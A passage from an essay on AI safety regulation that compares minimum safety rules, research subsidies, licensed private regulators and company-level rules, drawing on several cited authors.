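| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because a safer product earns it more. If a rule requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer can leave all the work to the specialist, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, so the worst one reduces safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some minimum always backfires as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

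A technology-forcing target wouldn't backfire in this way, because it would be above the level that companies reach without a rule. The model is a warning about weak rules that apply only to companies that adapt AI, and a reason to regulate the developer as well. In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without a rule, because each can rely on the other to do its share. This may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

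Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for safety, that a developer can reach any level of safety by spending enough, that regulators can measure and enforce it, and that the developer has no rivals. These assumptions leave out most of the reasons to doubt a forcing target for AI. For example, a company may earn nothing from reducing a catastrophic risk to people who aren't its customers. Laufer and colleagues also simulate a version in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and weak rules can backfire there too.

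### Paying for safety research

If nobody yet knows how to meet a target, a government could pay for the research first. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) recommends tax credits for safety research, preference for safer systems in government purchasing, and prizes. He writes that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". Even rich companies might respond to a subsidy, because it would change how they divide their resources. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team but, by Arbel's account, gave it only 1% to 2%.

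Arbel uses Volvo as a model. It made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. US federal law didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968. The example shows that a company can invent a safety device without a mandate, but not that others will install it. Many American vehicles still had no seat belts in 1970.

Companies could also game a subsidy. A more capable model often scores better on safety tests, so a developer could describe ordinary research as safety work. Arbel thinks modest credits wouldn't justify an elaborate scheme to do this. But relabelling may not need one, as carmakers found when they classified cars as trucks.

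A subsidy can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it could help a regulator set a binding target later by paying for the tests and early techniques that would show what is achievable.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose an industry that invents ways to regulate AI. The government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to achieve those results at the lowest cost, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to hire one of these regulators.

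Their example is the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. Experts would then judge whether each company's methods justify high confidence that attackers can't get dangerous help from a model. The requirement could supply some of the independent expertise that AI lacks, and the deadline would give investors a reason to fund it.

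The weakness is that developers choose and pay their own regulators, which gives the regulators a reason to be lenient. Hadfield replies that a private regulator would lose its whole business if the government found that it had failed. That threat works when failures are frequent enough to count, as with road accidents, but when the danger is a rare catastrophe, a careless regulator could look as good as a careful one for years. With only five to ten American frontier developers, each private regulator might also depend heavily on one or two clients.

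### Rules for companies, or more evidence first

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their example is a rule covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. Such a rule could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as a careless company letting a foreign government steal its methods. This approach is more a way of deciding who has to meet a forcing target than an alternative to one. Requirements could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

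They also think the main purpose of regulation, for now, may be to help governments understand the risks. That is a reasonable argument against setting a strict numerical target immediately, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Hadfield points out that most knowledge of what frontier models can do is inside the companies that build them. A government that waits will learn mainly what those companies choose to publish.

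Waiting could also mean waiting for a disaster. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports Russell's claim that the head of one AI company told him the best case would be an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. Russell didn't name the executive, so nobody can check the account. But car emissions give some reason to worry about waiting even without a disaster, since carmakers left the catalyst unused for years until Congress acted.
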